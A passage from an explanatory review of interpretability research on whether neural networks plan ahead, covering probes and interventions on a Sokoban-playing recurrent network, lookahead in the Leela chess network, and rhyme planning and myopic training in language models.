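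The language models might still have used the deeper lines in a way that the whole-tree method did not capture. To test this, Chen and colleagues edited the reasoning of three models and had them choose again. Removing the final decision and all the paragraphs about the chosen move changed the choice on 32 to 60 per cent of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences reduced this to no more than 4.5 per cent, and restoring the deeper lines as well lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points. The deeper text therefore had little effect on the choice, and the moves alone could not have shown this so directly. However, the shallow paragraphs may have contained conclusions that the model had drawn from deeper lines, and the models may have repeated some of the lookahead internally.

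The amount a model writes is a poor measure of how far it looks ahead, because it may go over the current position many times without looking more than one move ahead. *Can LLMs Play Ô Ăn Quan Game?* (2025), a study of a Vietnamese board game, measures "planning depth" by the number of steps a model generates for each move, which sometimes exceeded 250 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues left the same model out of their fitting because it produced fewer than 20 usable search trees.

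### What a pass and a failure support

Suppose an agent solves 90 per cent of ten-move mazes with a clear corridor and 88 per cent of matched mazes with a required detour of six moves. This rules out the corridor rule and any other rule under which the agent always moves closer to the target. If the mazes also have misleading branches, the agent must be using information about how the squares connect. But it may be searching forwards, spreading a signal back from the goal or applying a general learned rule. The result is good evidence that the agent will get around similar obstacles, which may be enough to predict its behaviour. It is weaker evidence of lookahead search, even if the agent's thinking time grows with the number of open squares.

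If an agent solves 90 per cent of the mazes with a clear corridor but only 5 per cent of those with a detour, it probably relies on heading towards the target. This conclusion depends on both kinds of maze requiring similar amounts of search, since a limited A* search could otherwise fail in the same way.

If an agent fails nearly all the mazes of both kinds, we learn little about its planning until we know that it can detect the walls, is trying to reach the target and can follow a given route. If it passes those checks, we can conclude that it did not plan well enough to solve these mazes in the time it had. It may still have an accurate map but search it too shallowly, like the agent in the ring that looked only one move ahead. Experimenters can test for this by giving the agent more time, or by moving the block closer to the point where it first chooses a route.

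## Reading and changing the plans of a Sokoban-playing network

The DRC is the recurrent Sokoban-playing network that walks in loops when it needs more time for computation. Two groups have examined its internals to see whether it chooses its moves by search or by a learned rule.

In Sokoban, a player who steps onto a box's square pushes the box one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way. To push a box left, the player must be on its right, so a route for a box works only if the player can get behind the box for each push. Because the player can't pull boxes, some pushes can't be undone. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) note in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* that a level becomes unsolvable if the player pushes a box into a corner that has no target.

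An immediate reward can lead the player to make such a mistake. Suppose a corridor has one entrance, and a box and its target are at the far end. Another target lies on the entrance square, with a box next to it. Pushing this box onto the near target earns a point at once, but it also seals the corridor, so the player can no longer earn the ten points for finishing the level. The right move is to push the box out of the way so that the player can still reach the box at the far end.

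Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on eight-by-eight boards until it solved 97.3 per cent of levels it had not seen. They then looked for plans in its activations, for signs that it evaluates those plans, and for proof that the plans affect its moves.

### Decoding the routes

Because the DRC's memory is laid out like the board, Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would also store its plan square by square. For each square, they looked for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". These labels depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers let it finish each level before labelling every square for every moment of play.

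Each layer holds 32 activations per square. A linear probe that chooses among five answers needs 160 weights, 32 for each answer. A probe that also takes input from the eight neighbouring squares needs 1,440. The comparison probes received only the board, encoded to show whether each square holds a wall, a box, a target, the agent or some combination of these.

The table gives each probe's F1 score, averaged over the five possible answers with equal weight. F1 is high for an answer only if the probe finds most of the squares with that answer and is usually right when it predicts it. The equal weighting matters because most squares are "never" squares, so a probe could otherwise score well by predicting "never" everywhere. A perfect score is 1.

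| What the probe predicts | Squares it sees | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Board only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's steps | 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's steps | 9 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box pushes | 1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box pushes | 9 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Probes trained on the network's activations score much higher than probes trained on the board alone, but the board-only probes are a weak baseline. The contents of a single square don't show which way a box will cross it, since that depends on walls and targets elsewhere. The success of the network probes shows that the network has already combined this distant information and stored the result at the square. Giving the probes nine squares instead of one doubles the board-only scores but raises the network scores much less, which suggests that the network stores most of the information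 at the square itself.

The decoded answers, drawn on the board as arrows, usually join up into routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of actions, one for each upcoming move. Probes with 10,240 weights, which took a whole layer as input, predicted the actions up to ten moves ahead only slightly better than probes given the board. The plan therefore seems to be more like a map with arrows than a list of instructions. Such a map shows the route of each box, but it doesn't show which route the agent will take first where routes cross.

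### How the arrows spread

To see how a plan develops, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five moves at the start of 1,000 levels. The network runs through its layers three times per move, so this gave it 15 extra internal steps. After each step, they decoded the arrows and compared them with what the agent later did. The match improved over the 15 steps in all three layers.

A better match shows that the plan is settling, but the plan may not be improving, since arrows can predict bad moves as well as good ones. The researchers therefore compared copies of the network saved during the first 50 million moves of training. The copies with the most accurate arrows also solved the most additional levels when given extra time. This is consistent with the network using the time to improve its plan, although many of its abilities were improving together at that stage.

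A test with sealed corridors gives a more specific reason for the delay. Bush and colleagues built 80 levels for each of several corridor lengths, all with the tempting target at the entrance. If information has to travel back from the far end, the agent should need more time when corridors are longer. To solve at least half the levels, it needed no extra waiting moves for two-square corridors, two for ten-square corridors and three for 14-square corridors.

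The researchers show the arrows for five of the longest corridors. At first the arrows lead the agent straight into the box by the entrance, which would push that box onto the near target. During the wait, a line of arrows grows backwards from the box at the far end. When the line reaches the entrance, the agent's planned first step changes to pushing the near box aside. A signal that spreads along possible routes would explain why the change comes just as the line arrives, whereas general slowness in reading the board would not.

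Other examples look more like evaluation. In one level, the network's arrows first lead a box down a short corridor. But after that push the agent would be standing in the corridor's mouth, where it couldn't reach the side it has to push from next. Within a few internal steps, the arrows switch to a longer route outside the corridor. In another level, the arrows lead two boxes to the same target, and then one box is rerouted to a different target. Bush and colleagues give five examples of each kind of change, all from levels they built by hand to make the arrows easy to follow. The examples show that the network can drop an unworkable plan, but not how often it does so.

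### Walls that appear and vanish

Bush and colleagues changed the walls during play in ten of these hand-built levels, turning them into novel-obstacle tasks in which the plan itself is visible. In five levels, they added a wall on an obvious route between a box and a target after the agent's first move. In the other five, they removed a wall after the first, second or third move to open a shorter route. Walls never changed during the network's training.

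The network replanned in all five levels where a new wall appeared. In one, the arrows led a box straight down to its target until the wall blocked the way. Over the next few moves, they changed to a route that went right, down, left and then up to the same target. When a wall vanished, the network switched to the shorter route in three levels and kept the old one in two.

Ten examples that Bush and colleagues picked to illustrate a point can't be used to estimate a success rate. Even if the five examples with new walls had been a random sample, an agent that replans only 55 per cent of the time would pass all five about one time in 20. Because the examples were picked, the true rate could be even lower. They are better evidence of what happens inside the network when it does respond.

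The two ignored shortcuts are informative because the usual explanations for missing a shortcut don't apply. The mice that ran round a missing obstacle may not have registered that it had gone, and Sutton's Dyna-Q agent missed a shortcut because it never tried the new opening. But the Sokoban network receives the whole board at every move, including the gap where the wall used to be. Either its old plan persisted in its memory, or its way of finding routes doesn't work on those boards. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat a completed route as finished and stop looking for a better one. Consistent with this, the shortcuts it ignored tended to open later (after the second and third moves) than the ones it used (after the first, first and second). However, five cases are far too few to establish a pattern.

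A proper version of this test would use hundreds of randomly generated levels. Experimenters could put the new wall on the decoded route in half of them and somewhere that doesn't affect the route in the rest, like the irrelevant fence moves in Iaria's experiment. They could then count the internal steps before the arrows change and check whether the change comes before the first push that depends on it.

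### Making the agent take the longer route

To test whether the arrows influence the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues used 50 hand-built levels. In 25 of them, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. In the other 25, it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Reflecting and rotating each level gave 200 of each type. The agent normally takes the short route. At every move, the researchers added the probe's "never" weights along the short route. Until the agent had set off along the long route, they also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of that route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

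As a control, they repeated this with random weights of about the same size. The table gives average success rates over five sets of weights.

| Route to be changed | Weights added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
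| Box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random weights did surprisingly well at changing the agent's path. Their success rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some sets must have worked far more often than others. In a level with only two paths, almost any disruption to the short one may send the agent down the long one. The clearest result is therefore for box routes in layer 3, where random weights almost never worked and the probes' weights worked four times out of five.

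Bush and colleagues also tried adding only the direction, without the "never" weights. This worked less well, and the drop was much greater for the agent's path than for the box's route. This suggests that the intervention on the agent's path works partly like a detour task inside the network, where the researchers mark the short path as one the agent won't use and the network finds the longer one itself. The arrows decoded after the intervention support this. In the examples, they show a connected plan along the long path, most of which the researchers had not written in.

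Because it is usually easier to make a network perform worse than better, Bush and colleagues built 200 more levels with a tempting target at a corridor entrance, none of which the agent could solve without extra thinking time. This time they added an arrow leading into the corridor, an arrow pushing the near box aside, or both. With suitable strengths and layers, these additions let the agent solve levels it had always failed, much as extra thinking time did. In layer 2, the arrow into the corridor was very effective, while the arrow for the box did no better than random weights. The arrow on the entrance square doesn't specify which way to push the box, so the network must have worked that out itself.

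### Kernels that extend and prune a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism that produces such arrows in another DRC, the one whose loops had shown that it used extra time. Each of its three layers has 32 activations per square, which gives 96 *channels*, each a map of the whole board. The researchers inspected all 96 by eye and found that they could read much of the plan without probes. In a channel for pushing right, for example, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there.

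The researchers classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as *path channels*. Twenty of these represent the routes of boxes, ten the route of the agent, and 29 a mixture of directions. The other 37 channels mostly hold the next move, the positions of objects, or nothing the researchers could interpret. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves ten to 50 steps away, which partly solves the problem of crossing routes. If one box has to cross a square going right and another has to cross it later going down, a long-term channel holds the second push until the agent has made the first.

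To check this classification, Taufeeque and colleagues stopped chosen channels from carrying information from one move to the next by setting their stored values to zero and letting the network recompute them from the current board. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent for the path channels and by 10.5 per cent for the rest. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also disrupted a random 37 of them, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3 per cent. The network therefore relies much more on information stored in the path channels, although the other channels also store some that matters.

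Changing the values in the path channels also changed the agent's next move. In a test on 10,000 moves, editing the box channels made the agent take a different action, chosen by the researchers, 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for probes. For the agent channels, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues think probes do worse because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Edits to the channels that hold the next move worked more than 98 per cent of the time, but those channels come after the planning, so their success is little evidence of how the network plans.

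The network builds its paths with *kernels*, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. One set of kernels responds to the board and switches on a few squares next to boxes and targets. Others pass activation from each square to its neighbours. For a channel that represents pushes to the right, a simplified version along one row is

new(x) = old(x) + k · old(x − 1) + k · old(x + 1) + b(x)

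Here x is the square's position in the row, k is a positive weight, and b(x) is the signal from the board, which is positive at the ends of a possible route and negative at obstacles. The real network splits this computation across several channels and layers.

Suppose a box is on square 1 of an open row and its target is on square 7, so the agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 6. Squares 1 and 6 on the board become active first, then squares 2 and 5 one round later, and squares 3 and 4 complete the route a round after that. Extending the route from the box alone would have taken five rounds instead of two.

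If there is a wall on square 4, the same kernels undo the path. The negative value at the wall spreads to squares 3 and 5, then to 2 and 6, and cancels the activation there. Other kernels let a path turn a corner by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it. When two directions are active on the same square, their channels inhibit each other and the stronger one suppresses the weaker. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the inhibiting connections, both routes stayed active.

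In one 20-by-20 level, a path growing back from the target went straight up past a junction, turned at a wall and ran into a dead end. A negative value then spread back from the dead end and weakened the path at the junction. The other branch grew until it met the path coming from the box. When the researchers made the negative value positive, the network kept the dead-end path and drew its route through the wall.

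Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this change in cases from 512 levels where part of a path had suddenly faded next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive saved the path in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, including the competition between directions.

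The network fails on zigzag levels more than 15 squares wide because activation in its path channels fades as a path grows and dies out after 10 to 15 squares. Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers reduce this failure. They multiplied the kernels that update the memory by 1.2, and the network could then solve zigzags up to 25 squares wide. This is strong evidence for their explanation, since a wrong one would be unlikely to lead to the right weights. Larger increases made the network unstable, and its paths could then get stuck in loops.

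The kernels may also explain the results with vanishing walls, although neither group has tested this. A new wall produces a negative signal that gradually erases the old route. When a wall vanishes, the old route stays at full strength and inhibits any new path, which has to build up from nothing. The network would be more likely to take a shortcut that opened early, before the old route had settled.

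### Planning, and a limited kind of search

The DRC most clearly meets two of the three conditions in Bush and colleagues' definition, forming plans and acting on them. Two methods of reading the activations find connected routes, and changing those routes changes what the agent does. Each route is a sequence of pushes, and the long-term channels preserve some of their order, which counts against the strict objection that a map of arrows is not a sequence of actions.

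Evaluation is harder to establish. Bush and colleagues support it mainly with hand-picked examples. The kernels give better evidence, because they move a path to the square the box would reach and reject the step if there is a wall. This is a simple prediction of a consequence, and the test on 512 levels shows that the rejections matter. The network uses it to check whether a route is possible more than how good the route is.

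Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two partly completed routes, one of 13 squares and one of seven, each missing two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which arrived with a stronger activation. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, the network chose the short one. It therefore seems to prefer whichever route connects first or most strongly. Normally that is the shortest route, because paths start growing together and grow at the same speed. Breadth-first search finds shortest routes for the same reason, without comparing their lengths.

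The network's process counts as lookahead search, at least for the route of a single box. Each extension of a path is a step to a possible future position, and alternative paths compete before the agent pushes the box. The network extends many paths at once, whereas an ordinary search program examines one position at a time, but both methods are search. Extending paths in parallel would also explain why the levels that needed more thinking were not the ones where A* had to examine the most positions, since the time this takes depends on the length of the route.

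The evidence for planning is weaker when it comes to the whole puzzle. In a full search of Sokoban, every state is a complete board, because each push changes where the other boxes and the player can go. The kernels spread paths across only the current board. The network does account for some effects of a push, such as when it drops a route that would seal a corridor. But Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain when it switches from one box to another, and choosing the order of boxes is much of why Sokoban is harder than a maze. They also found that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. In a detour test, an observer could easily mistake such a change for a sensible response to the obstacle.

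So the network has learned a rule that maps boards to moves, and part of that rule is a search for routes. It is still unclear whether the network also looks ahead through whole sequences of boards.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, a system that has learned to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning. They regard the path channels as a kind of value function. In 2024, they had described their Sokoban work as a first step towards detecting such systems and changing their goals. The network is a mesa-optimiser if using search to link boxes to targets counts as pursuing a goal. However, this goal is built into kernels that react to boxes and targets, and nobody has shown that the same machinery could be used for a different goal. The network is therefore a better example of learned search than of a system with its own goals.

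### Other networks and another game

Similar kernels appear in other training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRCs from different random starting points and searched them with an automatic method, which labelled a channel if it predicted future moves accurately enough. It found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original network. All four had kernels that extend paths forwards and backwards, and most showed clear inhibition between directions. The researchers did not repeat the ablations on these networks, so the evidence that the channels matter for solving levels still comes from one network.

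Bush and colleagues also tested a DRC with one layer that runs nine times per move, which solved 84.9 per cent of new levels, and one with nine layers that runs once, which solved 94.2 per cent. Probes found the same arrows in both, and adding the probes' weights could redirect both agents. They also studied a network of 24 blocks with no memory, which has to build its plan from scratch at every move. Its box routes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and its own path up to about the sixteenth, as if it first planned where the boxes should go and then how to get behind them. It had a workable plan by the tenth block in two of four example levels.

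Anokhin and colleagues applied the same kind of probe to new recurrent networks that run each layer only once per move. A four-layer network had a more complete plan at first, but a two-layer network's plan caught up over the next few moves, and the two networks played almost equally well. The two-layer network seems to have continued planning from one move to the next.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether groups of AI research agents could rediscover Bush and colleagues' findings. They gave the agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans. The agents had no access to the internet or to the original findings. Over three runs, they recovered 8.33 of the 11 findings on average. They did best at finding information with probes, did worse at changing the network's plan, and missed that the network plans from both ends.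 Chung co-wrote the original study, and it may have been in the AI models' training text, so this is weaker confirmation than a replication by an outside group would be.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks that suit Sokoban unusually well. They apply the same small kernels at every square, which is a natural way to extend a path one step at a time. The game's boxes and targets are also obvious places to start a path from either end. A network whose memory isn't laid out like the board, or one trained on a game without clear end points, might learn a very different method.

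Bush and colleagues' early results from a simple version of Pac-Man suggest that the probes used for Sokoban can miss a plan in another game. They trained a DRC to eat food in a maze while ghosts chased it. As in Sokoban, they probed it for the squares it would step onto at any later time, but found little sign of this information. Probes for only the next 16 moves did better, and the decoded squares formed connected paths that often led to a power pill or a ghost the agent could eat. The agent also revised large parts of these paths as it went. The researchers suspect that even the 16-move version only approximates what the network represents.

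## Evidence of lookahead inside chess networks and language models

The Sokoban networks trace routes across the current board. Chess is a harder test, because a good first move often depends on a position that will exist only after the opponent replies. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs that a network takes such positions into account in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024).

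"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" studies the neural network from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, without the search that normally accompanies it. The network takes in one position and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass through 15 layers. Even without search, it plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. It is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and it keeps a set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Its training targets came from searches by an earlier version of Leela, so it learned to predict in one pass what a search would choose. This training rewards lookahead and any rule of thumb that gives the same answer equally.

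### Altering the squares of future moves

In one puzzle, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the knight move is the first and the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, even though no piece moves there until the third move.

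The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best line of play. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple rules might be enough for those. They also discarded the puzzles Leela failed, because they would not have known which line to look for inside the network. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 per cent. Sacrifices like the one on g6 are common among them. In 83 per cent, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles. The results therefore apply to hard tactical positions that the network got right, and Leela may handle ordinary positions without lookahead.

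Jenner and colleagues used *activation patching* to find out which squares mattered. They made a slightly different version of each position, for instance by removing a piece, and chose changes that strongly affected Leela's move but barely affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on both versions, then repeated the original run with the activations for one square, at one layer, replaced by those from the altered version. If this lowered the probability Leela gave to the right move, that square had held information Leela needed to choose the move.

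In layer 10, patching the square of the third move reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. (The log odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)).) The square the researchers had altered and the square the first move goes to naturally have large effects too. Among the other 61 squares, the most influential one in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 to 37 per cent. The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the reply in these puzzles is usually obvious.

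The information also has to get from h4 to g6. In a transformer, *attention heads* move information between positions, and one head in layer 12 often moved this information from the third move's square to the first move's. Each head has 4,096 (64 × 64) connections between squares. Setting the connection between those two squares to zero in this head lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over ten per cent of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together.

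The best evidence that the network works out the consequences of moves comes from heads that follow the moves of a particular piece, such as the knight. When the third move was a knight move, the researchers stopped the knight heads from carrying information away from the square where the knight would land. The network could still represent the move, but was less able to use information about what the knight would attack from there. Across the puzzles with longer lines, blocking the heads for the right piece cut the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

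A probe given the first move's square and the activations after layer 12 also predicted the third move's square correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. The selection of puzzles made this prediction easier, because every puzzle had one clear best line and Leela had found its first move.

### Longer lines and second choices

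Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play per puzzle, so they could not show that Leela compares lines, as lookahead search requires. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined whether the same network does this, and also studied moves further ahead.

The probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh move they did only somewhat better than probes on a random network. Patching the square of the fifth move usually affected Leela's choice, but the size of the effect varied greatly with which moves landed on the same squares. The head in layer 12 mattered most for sacrifices like the one on g6. When the first three moves went to three different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Part of the mechanism that Jenner and colleagues found is therefore specialised. However, the same head also seemed to carry information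 back from the fifth and seventh moves when those moves formed a similar pattern, and a head that works at several distances is more useful for general lookahead than a separate rule for each distance.

To test whether Leela compares lines, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of about a half. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the odds of the first move of the other. We would expect this if the network scores each first move partly by what could follow it, then weighs the scores against each other. So Leela seems to compare alternatives by their consequences in these positions, at least for two lines of three moves each.

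Cruz cautions that the study cannot settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. A network could pass many of the same tests by learning that g6 and h4 matter together when certain pieces are around the king, without ever representing the board as it will look after the pawn has taken the knight. For future work, Cruz proposes changing the rules of chess slightly to tell the two apart. Learned patterns would then often lead to the wrong move, whereas a network that works out consequences might adapt if it could take in the new rule.

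### Solutions that the network drops

Even when a network looks ahead, it may choose its move on some other basis. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from each of Leela's layers directly to its output stage, which shows the move the network would make if it stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final layer did not. Using almost the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. The solutions to nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

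The lookahead itself worked in these positions. Patching the third move's square had a large effect, as before, and probes could decode the third move in up to 79 per cent of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 per cent of solved ones. But the right move involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of forgotten puzzles, and Leela usually replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues also found that the late layers increasingly favoured safe play. To test whether this preference caused the failures, they changed the activations in layer 13 so that Leela gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change solved 519 more and lost 129. Sacrifices are very common in puzzles, so the change might well make Leela worse in ordinary games.

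When the researchers ran Leela's own training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move 93 per cent of the weight on average, so bad training targets did not cause the forgetting. The network seems to have learned to play cautiously, which is sensible in most games, and to do so even in positions where caution loses a win.

An observer who saw only Leela's moves would conclude that it had missed these checkmates. In the same way, an agent could find the open route internally but still fail a detour task because a strong habit overrides the plan at the last stage. The usual explanation for why animals reach straight for food behind a transparent wall is similar. Conversely, researchers who find a planning mechanism in a network cannot assume that its behaviour will follow the plan.

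### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Researchers can look for lookahead in language models by studying how they write rhyming poems, since the last word of a line has to rhyme with an earlier one and the words before it have to lead there. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected it to improvise until the last word and only then look for a rhyme.

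The researchers trained a second network to reproduce much of the model's computation using 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a particular word. They then traced which features had led to "rabbit". Some of the most important were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

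The "rabbit" features also made the word "like", in the middle of the line, more probable by promoting features for comparisons. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to write a different line, "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems that had nothing to do with the injected word, and the model ended its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. When they changed the features at each token (a word or piece of a word) in the "carrot" poem, only the change at the line break had any effect.

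The injected word may influence the middle of the line partly through its meaning. One poem with an injected "rabbit" ended in "timid hare", so the features carried the idea of the animal as well as the word. Activating the idea of a rabbit will make a model write more about soft, hopping things, whether or not it is planning the last word. The change from a comparison to a plain statement in the "carrot" poem is harder to explain this way, because it alters the grammar to suit the ending.

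Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may plan only sometimes, or the features may miss some of its plans.

### A target without a search

In the "carrot" poem, the model met Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning, because the "rabbit" features affected both the last word and the words before it. Bush and colleagues' definition also requires the model to evaluate its plan. The experiment does not show that the model worked out lines ending in "rabbit" and "habit" and chose the better one.

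The model may not have compared the two candidate words, even though both were active together. The sound of "grab it" could activate both by association, and "carrot" could then strengthen "rabbit". The model would then have a target word without having checked any way of reaching it. Similarly, the mice that ran to the edge of a missing obstacle had a target that shaped their path, but they had not searched for a new route.

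An experimenter could build something like a blocked route into a poem by asking for a second line that obeys a rule, such as a strict length limit, that stops the most obvious rhyme from ending a sensible line. If the features for that word weakened at the line break and those for a workable ending grew stronger, the model would probably have checked in advance whether each word would work. If the model started writing towards the obvious rhyme and then struggled to finish the line, it probably had not checked.

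### Information that also serves the next word

Finding a later word in a model's activations is weaker evidence still, because the model might have computed that information only to predict the next token. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) set out two explanations, and a probe could find future words under either. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something at the current token that does not help predict the next token, because it will be useful later. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to be useful later too.

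Wu and colleagues separated the two by changing how a model learns. Let θᵢ be the model's weights as it uses them at token i, and let ℓⱼ be its error when it predicts the token after position j. Ordinary training adjusts the weights using

∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ for every pair with j ≥ i

The terms with j greater than i reward the model for computation at token i that reduces the error at a later token j. *Myopic training* keeps only the terms with j = i. A myopic model can still use what it computed at earlier tokens, but its training never rewards it for preparing for later ones. If it performs as well as an ordinary model, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary model's performance.

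The first experiment used a task that requires preparation. For each random number x, the network usually had to repeat x, but sometimes had to give the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten inputs, which is too much for a two-layer network to compute at once. With ordinary training, the network computed each sine as the number arrived. When 30 per cent of the answers required the sum, its error was 0.003. With myopic training the error was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 it would get by always answering zero. Transformers can therefore learn to prepare for later tokens when a task requires it.

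Ordinary text required much less preparation. For a model with GPT-2's design, the error was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier tokens had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of seeing earlier text. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do. However, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size in tests on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Those tests started from models already trained in the ordinary way, so the myopic versions may have kept some of their earlier preparation, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

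A later study of Gemma 2, a Google language model, also supports the breadcrumbs explanation, in which features that help predict the next token happen to help with later ones too. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) scored the model's features by how much pre-caching contributed to them, and trained simple predictors of tokens up to five places ahead. The predictors made less use of the features with high scores. This is good evidence about ordinary text at short range, but preparing ahead matters much more in a poem or a maze.

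Breadcrumbs and planning can also occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested their "accountant" example on models from the Qwen-3 family, with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the model with 14 billion parameters reliably wrote "an" when it should, and switching off its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. The models with four and eight billion parameters often failed, but they chose "an" more often when the activations of their "accountant" features were multiplied by five.

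The largest model is planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition. But it has to anticipate "accountant" to get the next token right, so even myopic training could teach it to do so. Pre-caching is more plausible for "rabbit". The first word after the line break was "His", which could begin many lines with many endings, so features for "rabbit" would have helped little with that prediction. Researchers could test this by training a model myopically on couplets and checking whether features for the last word still appear at the line break.

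Changing a model's activations tests whether it later uses the information they carry, while changing its training tests whether it would have computed that information without any reward for preparing. A breadcrumb, which is information computed for the current word that also helps predict later ones, will pass the first test if the model uses it ten words later.

### How many models plan their rhymes

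Lindsey and colleagues studied one closed model with a method that few others have the resources to repeat. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs far fewer resources on 23 open models with between one and 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average over lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference to the activations at a single token at the end of a new first line. The model's second line then tended to rhyme with "pain". For most of the models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally produced a correct rhyme. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism that is present in models with one billion parameters or more.

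That conclusion is too strong for most of the models. In all of them, the researchers could change the rhyme by altering activations at the last word of the first line. But this would also work on a model that doesn't plan and retrieves the rhyme from that word only when it reaches the end of the second line. Altering activations at the line break, where Lindsey and colleagues had found the plan in Claude, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

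In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two places directly in 14 models. They first trained probes to read the coming rhyme word from activations at the line break. These did far better than similar probes for reading eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, which did no better than guesses based on which tokens are common. In the largest model from each of three families, the rhyme was clearly easier to read at the line break than one token later. Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a poem with a different rhyme and counted how often the model switched to that rhyme. The table gives the results for patching every layer at once.

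| Model | Changed at the last word of the first line | Changed at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

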